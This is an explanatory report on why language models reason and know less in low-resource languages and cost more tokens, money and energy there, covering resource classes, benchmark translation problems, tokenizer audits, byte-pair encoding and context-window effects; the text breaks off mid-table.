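# Weaker reasoning, weaker knowledge and higher token costs of language models in low-resource languages

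## Low-resource languages and how models are tested in them

A large language model is a program that learns from huge collections of text to predict how a piece of writing continues. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models. A model's abilities in a language depend largely on how much text in that language its developers could train it on. A low-resource language has little digital text to train on, however many people speak it. In many of these languages, models reason less well than in English, get more facts wrong and need more computation to process the same message, and users usually bear the extra cost. These gaps vary by model, language and test, so a result for one model in Swahili is a poor guide to another model in Odia, or even to the same model on a different test.

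### Many speakers, little text

Dutch has about 29 million native speakers and Somali about 18 million. *The State and Fate of Linguistic Diversity and Inclusion* (Joshi, Santy and colleagues, 2020) used these languages to show that the amount of text in a language is only loosely related to its number of speakers. Dutch had 2 million Wikipedia articles, while Somali had 5,500.

They then sorted almost 2,500 languages into six classes by the amount of data available. They measured unlabelled text, meaning ordinary writing, by counting Wikipedia pages, and labelled data by counting the datasets in two large catalogues. Labelled data is text to which people have added something a program can learn from, such as a translation or a correct answer. Class 0 holds the 2,191 languages with almost nothing of either kind, which have about a billion speakers in all. Class 1 languages have some unlabelled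 text but hardly any labelled data, while class 2 languages have some unlabelled text and a small stock of labelled data. Languages in classes 3 and 4 are well represented online but have fewer labelled datasets than the seven languages in class 5, which include English, Spanish and Japanese.

Hämmerl, Dementieva and colleagues (2026), in *PLURAMATH*, a collection of mathematics problems in 18 under-served languages, list the class and the approximate number of native speakers for each language they cover. Five of them show the pattern:

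| Language | Main region | Native speakers | Resource class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polish | Poland | 45 million | 4 |
| Odia | Eastern India | 35 million | 1 |
| Amharic | Ethiopia | 32 million | 2 |
| Catalan | North-eastern Spain | 4 million | 4 |
| Chuvash | Volga region of Russia | 1 million | 1 |

Odia has almost nine times as many native speakers as Catalan but stands three classes below it. Much of the reason is that developers collect most training text from the web. *Multilinguality at the Edge* (Miranda, Hu and colleagues, 2026) points out that countries with very many languages, such as Papua New Guinea, Nigeria and Chad, are also among those that use the internet least. People who are seldom online leave little text there, however many of them there are. The text that does exist may also be poor. *Mind the (Language) Gap* (2025), a white paper from Stanford University's AI institute,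 HAI, describes languages such as Swahili and Burmese as having too little data overall and too little that represents the language and its culture well.

The six classes date from 2020, before today's language models, and the amount of text on the web has changed since then. *BYOL* (Zamir, Hamidouche and colleagues, 2026) therefore proposes four tiers based on the number of words in FineWeb2, a cleaned collection of web text in more than 1,000 languages. Its "low-resource" tier runs from 5 million to 2 billion words, and its "extreme-low" tier is below that. The tiers still don't match speaker numbers: Icelandic, with a small population, has a strong presence on the web, while Saraiki, with millions of speakers in Pakistan, does not. Most researchers still use the older classes, but not always with the same cut-off, so two studies of "low-resource languages" may have no language in common.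 For example, *Enhancing Low-Resource Language Reasoning via High-Resource Language Feature Transfer* (Song, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) counts Korean and Vietnamese as low-resource, although Joshi and colleagues had put both in class 4.

English is at the other end of the scale. *Toward LLMs Beyond English-Centric Development* (Takase and Honda, 2026) cites Meta's own figures, in which English made up 89.7% of the training text of Llama 2, a 2023 model. English made up only 43.0% of a sample that Takase and Honda drew from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Few developers publish such figures, so Takase and Honda estimated them for other open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. They had each model generate 100,000 stretches of text with no prompt, then identified the languages. By this estimate, English accounts for about 92% of the training text of Llama 3.1, 75%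 for Gemma 3 and 73% for Qwen 3. The method is indirect, but on Llama 2 it ranked the languages in roughly the same order as Meta's figures. In the Qwen 3 estimate, all the languages outside the web's ten most common ones together make up 1.0%.

### Tokens and reasoning traces

Language models read and write text as tokens, and companies bill by the token. A token can be anything from a single byte to a whole word. A program called a tokenizer splits text into tokens using a list of pieces based on which strings were common in the tokenizer's training text.

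Many recent models also write a reasoning trace, intermediate text that works through the problem before the final answer. The trace may not be in the user's language. For example, a model asked a question in Swahili will often restate it and reason in English, then reply in Swahili.

### Measuring a gap

Researchers test models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers, and report accuracy, the percentage of questions a model answers correctly. Subtracting a model's accuracy in one language from its accuracy in another can give a misleading measure of the gap between them.

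Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly on an English exam and 56 of 100 on an Amharic exam translated from a different English original. The raw gap is 24 points. If the model scores 70 on that English original, 10 of the 24 points came from harder questions. If native speakers then correct the mistranslations in the Amharic version and the model's score rises from 56 to 62, another 6 points came from bad translation. The remaining 8 points (70 − 62) are the model's real weakness in Amharic, a third of the raw gap.

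Most multilingual benchmarks use parallel items, which are the same test questions in several languages, so that differences in score do not come from differences in content. Nearly all of these benchmarks are translated from English, and the quality of the translations varies. For *PLURAMATH*, native speakers with degrees in mathematics or computer science checked machine translations of 500 problems in each language. They revised 496 in Chuvash, 427 in Polish, 126 in Amharic and fewer than ten in Odia. The typical faults were wrong mathematical terms, damaged formulas, clumsy grammar and untranslated words. Polish needed far more revision than Odia, whose drafts came from a model built for Indian languages. This suggests that the choice of translation system matters as much as how well resourced the language is.

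A mistranslated question lowers the score, since a model that reads it correctly will still be marked wrong. Machine translation can also raise scores, because its sentences tend to stay close to the English original, which makes them easier for a model that learned mostly from English. *Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence* (2026) tested 25 models and found that accuracy fell by 4.1 points on human translations but by only 0.6 points on translations made by a language model. *Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation* (2026) cites earlier work in which translation errors distorted conclusions most in low-resource settings.

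Varying the difficulty of a question while keeping its wording the same can help distinguish a faulty question from a weak model. *XLGoBench* (2026) does this with puzzles that a program generates from templates, which a person has checked in every language. The models tested, which included Gemma-4-31B and Gemini 3 Flash, scored close to 100% in all languages on the easiest puzzles, and scores differed between languages only from intermediate difficulty. Mistranslation is an unlikely explanation, because a garbled template would have lowered scores on the easy puzzles too. However, slightly awkward wording might still cause errors only in longer puzzles.

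Even a perfect translation of an American exam still tests the knowledge that its American writers chose to test. The alternative is to use questions written in the language itself, such as those from national school-leaving tests. To see how far the two approaches agree, Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues (2026), in *Gold vs. Translation*, gave 29 models a machine-translated version of MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice exam of general knowledge, in Swedish, Danish, Norwegian, Estonian and Lithuanian, and compared the results with those from locally written tests. Where a local test covered ordinary school and university subjects, the translated exam ranked the models in nearly the same order, with agreement as high as 0.89, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation. For questions about Swedish people and events, agreement dropped to 0.51. Strong models do well on almost any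 test, so Thellmann and colleagues also adjusted for each model's size and general command of the language. After that adjustment, the translated exam added no significant information about which models knew facts about Sweden. The test of those facts was also the only local test in which models had to write out an answer instead of choosing one, which may explain part of the result.

Locally written questions have no English version to compare against, so a low score may mean only that the questions are hard. This makes them worse than parallel items for measuring the gap with English, but they are better for finding out whether a model is useful to local people.

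### Confidence and calibration

A wrong answer does less harm if the model signals low confidence. Researchers measure a model's confidence by prompting it for a percentage or by computing one from the probabilities it assigns to possible answers. Calibration is how closely that confidence matches the model's accuracy.

If a model answers ten questions in English with 80% confidence in each answer and gets eight right, it is well calibrated. If it answers the same questions in Odia with 75% confidence in each and gets five right, its accuracy has dropped by 30 points but its confidence by only five. Its overconfidence in Odia, measured as average confidence minus accuracy, is 25 points. A user who sees only the confidence percentages would think the Odia answers are almost as good as the English ones.

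A model can be well calibrated and still be wrong often. If it gives 50% confidence on each of ten questions and gets five right, it is perfectly calibrated but not much help. Average confidence can also match accuracy when individual confidence ratings are unreliable. Suppose a model gives 100% confidence on five answers, three of which are right, and 60% on another five, all of which are right. Its average confidence and accuracy are both 80%, so its measured overconfidence is zero, but its 100% ratings shouldn't be trusted. The important question for low-resource languages is whether confidence falls along with accuracy. On the human translations in *Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence*, confidence fell by 2.2 points and accuracy by 4.1.

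### Four ways to get an answer wrong

Wrong answers are scored the same whatever their cause. A model may fail to understand the question, fail to reason its way to the answer, lack a necessary fact, or fail to express an answer it has found.

Kang, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multilingual Reasoning Gaps Emerge in Reasoning Language Models?*, isolated failures of understanding by giving a model a mathematics problem in a language such as Swahili and starting its reasoning trace with a correct English translation. Any improvement must then come from understanding the question better. With Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, accuracy on easy Swahili problems rose from 29.3% to 88.0%, compared with 96.5% in English without any help. In one of the unaided traces, the model wrote that the Swahili was confusing and then overlooked a condition about a bad orange. Failures of understanding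 accounted for the largest part of the gap in most of their tests, which covered ten languages, several sizes of Qwen3 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. These are small models, and larger ones presumably read Swahili better, but *Measuring the Cross-Lingual Comprehension Gap* (2026) still found lower comprehension outside English in all five models it tested, with generally larger gaps in the lower resource classes. Claude Sonnet 5 had both the best English score and the widest gap.

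Failures of reasoning are harder to identify. Kang and colleagues attribute to reasoning whatever part of the gap their other measurements don't explain, so this category also includes the effects of anything they did not measure. Song and colleagues searched two small models, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen2.5-7B, for patterns of activity that appeared when a model solved a problem in English but not when it failed the same problem in another language. They then strengthened those patterns while the model worked in the other language. For Gemma-2-9B, this closed roughly a quarter to a third of the gap on two mathematics tests, which suggests that the model already had some of the ability but did not use it in the other language. Some of the evidence is weak. In Vietnamese, for example, strengthening randomly chosen patterns worked slightly better than strengthening the selected ones.

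A school mathematics problem contains nearly everything needed to solve it, but a model can't use reasoning to answer a question about a local river or a national poet if it never learned the name. Takase and Honda's results give a reason to treat missing facts as a separate kind of failure. Among models of up to 32 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), scores on translated tests in Japanese rose with the total amount of training in any language, while scores on questions about Japanese culture rose with the amount of training in Japanese. Extra training on Japanese text raised the score of one version of Llama 3.1 from 27.5% to 65.5% on a Japanese quiz, but only from 53.2% to 60.0% on Japanese mathematics. Japanese is a class 5 language, so developers can address the problem by training on more Japanese text, but that much text may not exist in Chuvash.

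A model can also have the right answer but fail to express it, because it writes ungrammatically, switches language or ignores the required format. Hämmerl and colleagues, for example, give no credit for a correct number outside a marked box. Kang and colleagues tested for failures of expression by taking the answer from the reasoning trace instead of the final reply. On the easy Swahili problems, this raised accuracy by only 2.4 points. But most of those answers are numbers, which look the same in Swahili and English. Writing a letter to a landlord or explaining a diagnosis requires much better Swahili.

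## Counting the tokens for one sentence in 200 languages

Tokenizers split some languages into many more tokens than others, which puts those languages at a disadvantage before a model has understood or answered anything. In autumn 2026 the Coalition for Language Equity in AI Research (CLEAR) published an audit of these differences. It ran the main AI laboratories' tokenizers on FLORES-200, a set of sentences professionally translated into about 200 languages. Because the sentences have the same meaning in each language, differences in token counts can come only from the language, its script, the tokenizer or the translators' choices.

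### The most and least expensive languages

For each tokenizer, CLEAR divided the number of tokens in the most expensive language by the number in the cheapest. Across the 20 languages most common on the web, Infobae, a Spanish-language news site, puts this ratio between 1.5 and 3.1 for almost every model. IT之家's *新研究称AI模型使用成本受不同语种影响，Token消耗量最高可相差17倍* (2026), a Chinese summary of coverage by the magazine Rest of World, gives a range of 1.5 to 5, which presumably includes the exceptions. Across all 200 languages, the ratio ran from 2.7 to 17. Infobae lists these results:

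| Tokenizer | Tokens in the most expensive language ÷ tokens in the cheapest |
|---|---|
| NLLB-200 (Meta's translation model) | 2.7 |
| Gemini and Gemma (Google) | 5.1 |
| Claude Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 (Anthropic) | 9.3 |
| Llama, fourth generation (Meta) | 9.5 |
| Qwen 3 (Alibaba) | 10.5 |
| Qwen 3.6 (Alibaba) | 13.1 |
| GPT-5 and gpt-oss (OpenAI) | 13.8 |
| Llama, third generation (Meta) | 14.8 |

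CLEAR converted the ratios into letter grades. Most models got an F. Google's got a B, and no other general-purpose model did better. The only A went to NLLB-200, which Meta built to translate between 200 languages. CLEAR concedes that the comparison is unfair, since a general-purpose model must also handle code and mathematics, but argues that NLLB-200 shows what a vocabulary designed for many languages can achieve.

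The ratio depends on only two languages per tokenizer, so it is a poor guide to the other 198. CLEAR also measures the share of languages that need less than twice as many tokens as the language that needs the fewest. GPT-5, which got an F, has the highest share of any model, at 78%. Its tokenizer handles about 156 languages fairly evenly and a few of the remaining 44 or so very badly. Google's tokenizer has a much milder worst case, but more languages need at least twice the minimum number of tokens. Which tokenizer is better depends on the language, and GPT-5's high share does little for a speaker of Shan, in Myanmar.

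The ratio can also rise without any language needing more tokens. Suppose a text took 100 tokens in the language that needed the fewest and 1,050 in the one that needed the most. If a new tokenizer cut the 100 to 80 and left the 1,050 unchanged, the ratio would rise from 10.5 to 13.1. Qwen's ratio rose by the same amount between versions, which Infobae describes as getting worse. The ratio alone isn't enough to tell whether any language now needs more tokens.

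CLEAR's ratio also differs slightly from the token premium, which compares a language's token count with English's rather than with the lowest count in any language. If another language needs fewer tokens than English, the largest premium will be somewhat below the ratio.

### How byte-pair encoding builds a vocabulary

A tokenizer's vocabulary usually contains letters, common words and common parts of words, a compromise that Tars describes in *Estonian makes LLMs work harder*. A vocabulary of only whole words could not represent a word missing from the list, while a vocabulary of single letters could spell anything but would produce very long sequences. Most developers build the mixed vocabulary with byte-pair encoding.

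The method starts from bytes, the numbers from 0 to 255 in which computers store text. In UTF-8, the standard encoding on the web, an unaccented Latin letter takes one byte, a Cyrillic or Arabic letter takes two, and a Malayalam, Burmese or Ethiopic (Ge'ez, the script of Amharic) character takes three. The starting vocabulary contains all 256 bytes, so the tokenizer can represent text in any script from the start, though inefficiently.

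A training program then counts how often each pair of neighbouring tokens occurs in a collection of text. It joins the most frequent pair into a new token, adds that token to the vocabulary and counts again. It repeats this until the vocabulary reaches a size the developers chose in advance.

Take a tiny collection that contains "the" ten times, "then" five times, "this" four times and the Amharic greeting ሰላም (*selam*) twice. The greeting has three characters and so nine bytes. In the hexadecimal notation that programmers use, these are E1 88 B0, E1 88 8B and E1 88 9D. The first two bytes are the same in all three characters, because UTF-8 gives neighbouring characters in a script the same opening bytes. The first four merges go as follows:

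| Merge | Pair joined | Occurrences | Tokens in "then" | Tokens in ሰላም |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | | | 4 | 9 |
| 1 | t + h | 19 | 3 | 9 |
| 2 | th + e | 15 | 2 | 9 |
| 3 | E1 + 88 | 6 | 2 | 6 |
| 4 | the + n | 5 | 1 | 6 |

If the developers had set the limit at four merges, "then" would now be one token and ሰላם would be six.

The next two merges would both join parts of "this", whose pairs each occur four times. The first Amharic merge would be the seventh, and the greeting would need five more after that to become a single token.

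The tokenizer splits new text by applying the same merges in the same order. The word "they" becomes "the" and "y", although it never occurred in the training collection. Any Amharic character whose bytes begin with E1 88 becomes two tokens, one for those two bytes and one for the last byte.

### From 13 tokens to 78

CLEAR uses the example sentence "People should benefit from AI, regardless of the language they speak". GPT-5's tokenizer splits it into 13 tokens in English, 26 in Malayalam and 78 in Amharic. The English count is close to the minimum because eleven words, a comma and a closing full stop make 13 at one token each.

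The Amharic version gets two tokens per character. An Ethiopic character takes three bytes, so one of the two tokens must hold two bytes, as in the toy example, although Infobae describes them as one byte each. Every character in the Ethiopic alphabet starts with one of only six two-byte pairs, so six merges are enough to reduce every character from three tokens to two. Reducing it to one takes a separate merge for each character, and those combinations are evidently too rare in OpenAI's tokenizer training text.

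At two tokens each, 78 tokens are about 39 characters. The English sentence has 69, counting spaces and the full stop. The Amharic is therefore much shorter on the page, since each of its characters stands for a consonant and a vowel together. The sixfold premium has two parts:

- Storage: 39 characters at three bytes each make 117 bytes, against 69 for the English, or 1.7 times as many.
- Merging: an English token covers 5.3 bytes on average (69 ÷ 13) and an Amharic token 1.5 (117 ÷ 78), a difference of 3.5 times.

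Multiplying 1.7 by 3.5 gives about 6. These figures are rough because they ignore the spaces in the Amharic, but most of the premium clearly comes from the missing merges, and less from UTF-8.

The Malayalam count supports this reading. Malayalam characters also take three bytes each, and the script is just as unlike the Latin alphabet, yet the sentence takes 26 tokens, a third as many as in Amharic. A count that low is possible only if the vocabulary contains many longer pieces of Malayalam.

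### What changed after 2023

*Language Model Tokenizers Introduce Unfairness Between Languages* (Petrov, La Malfa and colleagues, 2023) had made the same kind of comparison with the tokenizer that ChatGPT and GPT-4 then used. The same text took about 1.6 times as many tokens in Italian as in English, 2.6 times as many in Bulgarian, 3 times as many in Arabic and up to 15 times as many in Shan. The differences persisted even in tokenizers designed for many languages.

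OpenAI has since doubled its tokenizer's vocabulary, from 100,277 tokens for GPT-4 to 200,019 for GPT-5, according to the University of New Mexico's *LLM literacy series*. This made no difference for everyday English. A sentence about buying a train ticket to Tokyo takes 13 tokens under both, because each word already had its own token. The added tokens could therefore go largely to other languages, and GPT-5's 78% suggests that many of them benefited. The worst case changed little, from about 15 times as many tokens as English in 2023 to 13.8 times as many as the language with the fewest in 2026.

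Indian and African languages are now spread across most of this range. Malayalam, at twice the English count, is near the low end, and Amharic, at six times, is closer to the middle. Santali, a language of eastern India, has its own alphabet, Ol Chiki, which CLEAR puts among the worst-served scripts along with Burmese, Tibetan, Khmer, Lao and Tifinagh, the script of the Berber languages of North Africa. CLEAR also stresses how many people the extra tokens affect, citing 266 million speakers of Bengali, 288 million of Urdu and about 200 million of Punjabi. But FLORES-200 has Punjabi only in Gurmukhi, the script used in India, while most Punjabi speakers live in Pakistan and write it in a form of the Arabic script, for which token counts may be quite different.

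Most large African languages, such as Swahili, Hausa and Yoruba, use the Latin alphabet and avoid the worst of the problem, but not all of it. Yoruba marks tone and vowel quality with accents and dots, and a letter such as ọ́ can take five bytes, while a plain "o" takes one. Lundin, Zhang and colleagues found in *The Token Tax* that higher fertility (more tokens per word) predicted lower accuracy across 16 African languages.

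Fertility exaggerates how many extra tokens a language needs if the language packs a lot into each word. The Estonian word *raamatukogudes* means "in the libraries". If a tokenizer uses four tokens for it and one for each of the three English words, fertility is 4 in Estonian and 1 in English, but the token premium is only 4 ÷ 3, or 1.33. The premium avoids this problem but requires parallel text, which many languages lack.

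### Script, training text and the language itself

CLEAR considers script the decisive factor. It rules out the simplest alternative, that some languages need longer texts, because even Shan, which has the longest texts in FLORES-200, uses only 42% more characters than English. The coalition's best evidence for the role of script is Asturian, a small language of northern Spain that has no data in Common Crawl. Asturian shares an alphabet and many letter sequences with Italian and other Romance languages that do have data. It therefore needs few tokens, because the merges a tokenizer learned from Italian also work on Asturian.

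But Malayalam shows that text in a non-Latin script can need fairly few tokens, so script is probably not a separate cause from training text. A better explanation is the total amount of training text in a script, across all languages. Asturian can benefit from text by hundreds of millions of writers in related languages. Amharic can benefit only from Tigrinya and a few others that have little text themselves, and Santali has almost no other languages to benefit from. This would also explain why low-resource status predicts token costs so poorly.

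Script alone does not explain why some languages take more tokens than English. Estonian uses the Latin alphabet, but Tars, a data scientist at the Institute of the Estonian Language, notes that an Estonian sentence can have fewer characters than its English translation and still take more tokens. She gives two reasons: Estonian has many case endings and compounds, so any single form of a word is rare, and English probably dominates the training text. It is impossible to separate these two causes in a commercial tokenizer.

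An experiment can separate them by giving each language its own tokenizer. Arnett, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining and Mitigating Crosslingual Tokenizer Inequities*, trained about 7,000 tokenizers for 97 languages, each on a single language. They varied the merging method, vocabulary size and amount of training text, then compared languages under equal conditions. Token premiums varied widely even though no language had to share vocabulary space with English or had less training data than the others.

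So unequal training data can't be the whole explanation. Arnett and colleagues also tested whether premiums depended on how closely the training text resembled the text used to measure them, and found no effect. Premiums did depend on vocabulary size and on the rule for cutting text into chunks before merging.

That rule usually splits text at spaces, so no token can span two words. Its effect depends on how a language uses spaces. Vietnamese puts a space between syllables, so every syllable takes at least one token, however common the word. Estonian attaches case endings to the noun, so a frequent form could in principle become a single token where English would need three. Burmese, Khmer and Lao mostly don't put spaces between words, so a chunk in these languages can be a whole phrase.

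The experiment doesn't show how much of a 14-fold ratio comes from the languages themselves. A tokenizer trained only on Amharic would join the bytes of every common character within its first few hundred merges, eliminating the byte fragments that make up much of GPT-5's count. The extreme ratios in CLEAR's audit therefore seem to come mostly from shared vocabularies, though a smaller difference would remain even if every language had its own vocabulary.

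Removing the vocabulary altogether would also leave languages unequal. In models that read raw bytes, Petrov and colleagues found that Burmese or Tibetan text takes more than four times as many units as Chinese. All three scripts use three bytes per character, but a Chinese character often stands for a whole word. Shan would need roughly four times as many bytes as English, because it uses 42% more characters at three bytes each. That ratio is far lower than 15, but English would lose its merges too, and a model would have to process about five times as many units for the same English text.

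### Larger and better-divided vocabularies

The most obvious remedy is a larger vocabulary, but that makes the model bigger. A model stores a list of numbers, called an embedding, for every token. With 4,096 numbers per token, 100,000 additional tokens add about 410 million parameters, or 820 million if the model keeps a separate table for its output. The larger figure is about a tenth of a model with 8 billion parameters, though a trivial share of the largest models. A larger vocabulary also requires more computation, because the model computes a probability for every token in the vocabulary each time it generates one. The rarest tokens appear so seldom in training that the model may never learn to use them well.

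Arnett and colleagues found that enlarging the vocabulary did not reduce premiums, but choosing a suitable size for each language reduced them considerably. When a shared vocabulary grows, ordinary byte-pair encoding adds the most frequent remaining pairs, as when the fifth and sixth merges in the toy example went to "this". Google's Gemma 3 and Meta's NLLB-200 both have vocabularies of roughly 260,000 tokens, yet Gemma 3's ratio is almost twice as high. Meta's researchers built their vocabulary from text in which they had deliberately over-represented small languages.

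Some scripts need very little vocabulary space to give each character its own token. Amharic uses roughly 300 characters, so this would take up 0.15% of GPT-5's vocabulary and cut the example sentence from 78 tokens to about 39, or from six times the English count to three. Ol Chiki, with 30 letters, would need even less space. Using fewer than one token per character takes more space, because it requires thousands of tokens for common syllables and words, each taking a place that could have gone to a piece of English, Chinese or Python code.

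Parity-aware merging builds this redistribution into the algorithm. Before each merge, it finds the language that currently needs the most tokens for the same parallel text, then joins the most frequent pair in that language instead of the most frequent pair overall. Suppose "then" and ሰላም were translations of each other. Amharic starts at nine tokens and English at four, so the first three merges all go to Amharic and bring it down to four. If the fourth goes to English, English ends up at three tokens and Amharic at four, whereas ordinary merging left them at one and six.

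The parity-aware version needs 55 tokens to represent the whole toy collection, compared with 39 for ordinary merging, because English words make up most of the collection and are now split into more tokens. With a vocabulary of 200,000, the increase should be much smaller, since the English merges it drops are the last ones, for strings that hardly ever occur. The method needs parallel text in every language it is meant to help, which excludes most of the world's languages.

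Developers could also let merges cross spaces, so that a frequent phrase such as "of the" becomes one token. Arnett and colleagues trained tokenizers this way and found that they reduced the premiums and shortened text overall. This makes the method more attractive than remedies that give one language more room by taking it from another, although the evidence comes from single-language tokenizers. In a shared vocabulary, common English phrases would usually take places from Amharic syllables unless some rule protected the smaller language.

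### Adding tokens to a finished model

Developers have to make all of these changes before training, because a model learns its embeddings for one vocabulary and replacing the tokenizer afterwards makes them useless. For an existing model, the practical alternative is to keep the old vocabulary and add tokens to it.

A developer can add tokens for strings that are common in, say, Amharic and that the tokenizer currently breaks into many pieces. Each new token needs an embedding. The developer can start from the average of the old pieces' embeddings and then train the model further on Amharic text, or leave the model unchanged and search for an embedding that produces nearly the same response as the original pieces. The second method takes far less compute, but it shortens the input without adding any knowledge of Amharic. If the training text contained hardly any Amharic, the new embedding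 can only reproduce the model's poor response to the old pieces.

Either way the developer risks some loss of quality, because a single new embedding has to replace several old ones in every context where the string occurs. Further training on one language can also weaken a model in others. Only someone with access to the parameters can make these changes. A university in Addis Ababa could extend Gemma or Qwen, but it would have to rely on Anthropic to extend Claude or OpenAI to extend GPT-5.

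People who build products for these languages disagree somewhat about where to start. Raoul Nanavati, who runs the Mumbai speech company Navana.ai, emphasises open data. His example in IT之家's summary is RESPIN, which collected text and recordings from native speakers of 38 dialects. Dheemanth Reddy, the head of Maya Research, agrees that the shortage of good digital text is the root cause, but he doesn't expect more data to close the gap unless laboratories also redesign their tokenizers. The evidence on Amharic supports Reddy's view, at least for scripts that few languages share. Ethiopic characters would eventually get their own tokens if there were more training text, but a developer could simply add the 300 characters to the next vocabulary.

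Pratyush Choudhury, a co-founder of the Indian investment fund Activate AI, thinks complete equality between languages is unrealistic. He wants the major laboratories to justify large and lasting gaps, and to publish what it costs to complete tasks of equal difficulty in each language. Token counts for a fixed set of sentences don't measure that cost, because it also depends on how much the model writes before it reaches an answer.

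## What extra tokens cost in money, energy and accuracy

A high token premium makes a model slower and more expensive to use, and means that less text fits in its context window, the maximum number of tokens it can handle at once. Suppose a company charges $10 per million input tokens and a user asks for a summary of a report. The report takes 10,000 tokens in English but 60,000 in a language with a premium of six, as CLEAR's Amharic sentence had with GPT-5's tokenizer. The table assumes that the summary also takes six times as many tokens, and that the model processes 10,000 input tokens a second, generates 50 output tokens a second and has a context window of 128,000 tokens.

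| | English | Premium of six |
|---|---|---|
| Report | 10,000 tokens | 60,000 tokens |
| Bill for reading the report | $0.10 | $0.60 |
| Summary | 500 tokens | 3,000 tokens |
| Time to read and write | 11 seconds | 66 seconds |
| Context window left afterwards | 92% | 51% |
| Reports that fit in the window | 12 | 2 |

Most of the delay comes from writing the summary. *EnergyLens* (2026), a study of the energy that models use, separates processing input from writing output. A model processes its input tokens together, so its speed is limited by how fast the chip can calculate. It writes output one token at a time, and for each token the chip has to fetch the model's parameters from memory, which takes longer than the calculation.

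The summary also adds to the bill. Output tokens cost four to eight times as much as input tokens in the price lists that Lundin and colleagues compare. At five times the input price, or $50 per million tokens, the summary would cost 2.5 cents in English and 15 cents in the other language.

### Why bills differ from premiums

The cost rises by the full premium only if every part of the exchange is in the user's language. Many models reason in English whatever language the question is in. If the model in the example also wrote 5,000 tokens of English reasoning for each user, its output would be 5,500 tokens for the English user and 8,000 for the other, only 1.45 times as many. *mmPISA-bench* (2026), a test of reasoning in 43 languages, found that a Claude model needed 2.71 times as many input tokens in Thai as in English, but only 2.01 times as many output tokens. The whole test cost 2.22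 times as much in Thai, and the model's accuracy was 5.1 points lower.

The premium also doesn't show the total cost, because it only compares each language with English under the same tokenizer. *M-GATE* (2026), another multilingual benchmark, found that the tokenizer of Claude 4.7 and 4.8 fits only 3.1 characters of English into a token, while others fit 4.2 to 4.8. An English text of 4,500 characters takes about 1,000 tokens at 4.5 characters each and 1,450 at 3.1. If a translation took twice as many tokens as the English under both tokenizers, the premiums would be equal, but the user would pay for 2,900 tokens instead of 2,000 with the less efficient one. Someone choosing a model for Khmer should therefore compare the cost of the same Khmer text on each model. *M-GATE* found that the choice of tokenizer alone can change the cost for the same language by a factor of four to six.

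Ahia, Kumar and colleagues (2023) made the first systematic study of these bills, covering 22 languages, in *Do All Languages Cost the Same?*. ChatGPT's tokenizer at the time needed up to five times as many tokens for Telugu and Georgian as for languages in the Latin alphabet. Having ChatGPT summarise news articles cost them up to four times as much in Telugu and Amharic as in English. They wrote the instructions in English for every language, which probably kept the difference in cost below fivefold.

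ChatGPT could then handle only 4,096 tokens at a time. Users can often improve a model's answers by putting a few solved examples in the prompt, but most of the Telugu and Amharic articles left no room for even one. In most languages where examples did fit, ChatGPT did better with them, so Ahia and colleagues suspect that Telugu speakers missed the same improvement. BLOOMZ, an open-weight model they also tested, gained nothing from examples, so a lack of room for them lowers accuracy only if the model benefits from them. A window of 128,000 tokens is 31 times larger and easily holds a Telugu article and several examples, so the limit now affects longer material, such as a court file or a month of conversation.

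To estimate how much room is left, Roy, Roy and Patel (2026), in *Measuring the Tokenization Premium*, divide the context window by the premium. For a premium of six, a window of 128,000 tokens holds as much content as 21,000 tokens of English. They applied this to 120 short texts that teach beginners to fix errors in Python code, in English and five other languages:

| Language | Premium, GPT-4o | Premium, Qwen2.5-7B | Usable share of GPT-4o's window |
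|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 1.72 | 4.86 | 58% |
| Bengali | 1.56 | 4.50 | 64% |
| Tamil | 2.09 | 6.55 | 48% |
| Yoruba | 2.37 | 3.18 | 42% |

Only the Hindi and Bengali texts were fully checked by speakers of the language. The texts also keep English error names and code, which makes the premiums lower than in ordinary prose.

For texts this short, the extra cost is trivial. At GPT-4o's price, 1,000 Tamil questions cost 14 cents more as input than 1,000 English ones. The context window matters more for a tutoring program, because it has to hold earlier lessons and documentation. Schools with a poor internet connection may prefer to run an open-weight model on their own computers, where the extra tokens take up memory and time instead of money.

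Roy and colleagues conclude from the difference between GPT-4o and Qwen2.5 that commercial companies have invested more in multilingual vocabularies than the makers of open-weight models have. That seems too broad, because OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss uses the same tokenizer as GPT-5, and Google's open-weight Gemma uses the same one as Gemini. A school could therefore avoid much of the token penalty by choosing a newer open-weight model.

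### Energy can rise faster than the token count

In a paper for EMNLP, a conference on language processing, researchers at the universities of Michigan, Aberdeen and Cambridge compared how much energy language models use in English and in other languages. Rediff's *Generative AI Consumes More Energy For Non-English Texts* (2026) reports that most Western European languages took at most twice as much energy as English, while Hindi took about eight times as much, Bengali more than 15 times, Tibetan 180 times and Southern Pashto 188 times.

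Naihao Deng, one of the researchers, gave more detailed figures for Hindi on one task. The models used 8.5 times as much energy in Hindi (141,771 joules) as in English (16,762 joules). They used twice as much energy per token, 0.20 joules in Hindi compared with 0.10 in English. Dividing total energy by energy per token gives about 709,000 tokens for Hindi and 168,000 for English, so Hindi took roughly four times as many tokens.

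Accuracy was 75.9% in Hindi and 94.6% in English, so each correct answer in Hindi took 10.5 times as much energy as one in English. The whole Hindi test used enough energy to run a 10-watt bulb for just under four hours, and the English test used enough to run it for about half an hour. These amounts are small, but they become significant when hundreds of millions of people use a model every day. Miranda and colleagues cite estimates that running a model can account for up to 90% of the energy it consumes over its lifetime, including training.

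The fourfold token count is close to the Hindi premium that Roy and colleagues measured for Qwen2.5-7B, but far above the 1.72 they measured for GPT-4o. The eightfold energy figure therefore probably doesn't apply to models with newer tokenizers.

A token of Hindi takes more energy than a token of English, even though the model does much the same calculation for both, probably because the Hindi text is longer in tokens. A chip processes requests in batches so that each time it fetches the model's parameters from memory, it can use them for every request in the batch. It also has to store data for every earlier token of each request, so longer texts fill the memory sooner. Fewer requests then fit in a batch, and each one accounts for a larger share of the energy.

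Chung, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do the Joules Go?*, measured this with Qwen 3 32B, an open-weight model that can work with or without a reasoning trace:

| | Conversation, no reasoning | Problem-solving with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens written per answer | 627 | 7,035 |
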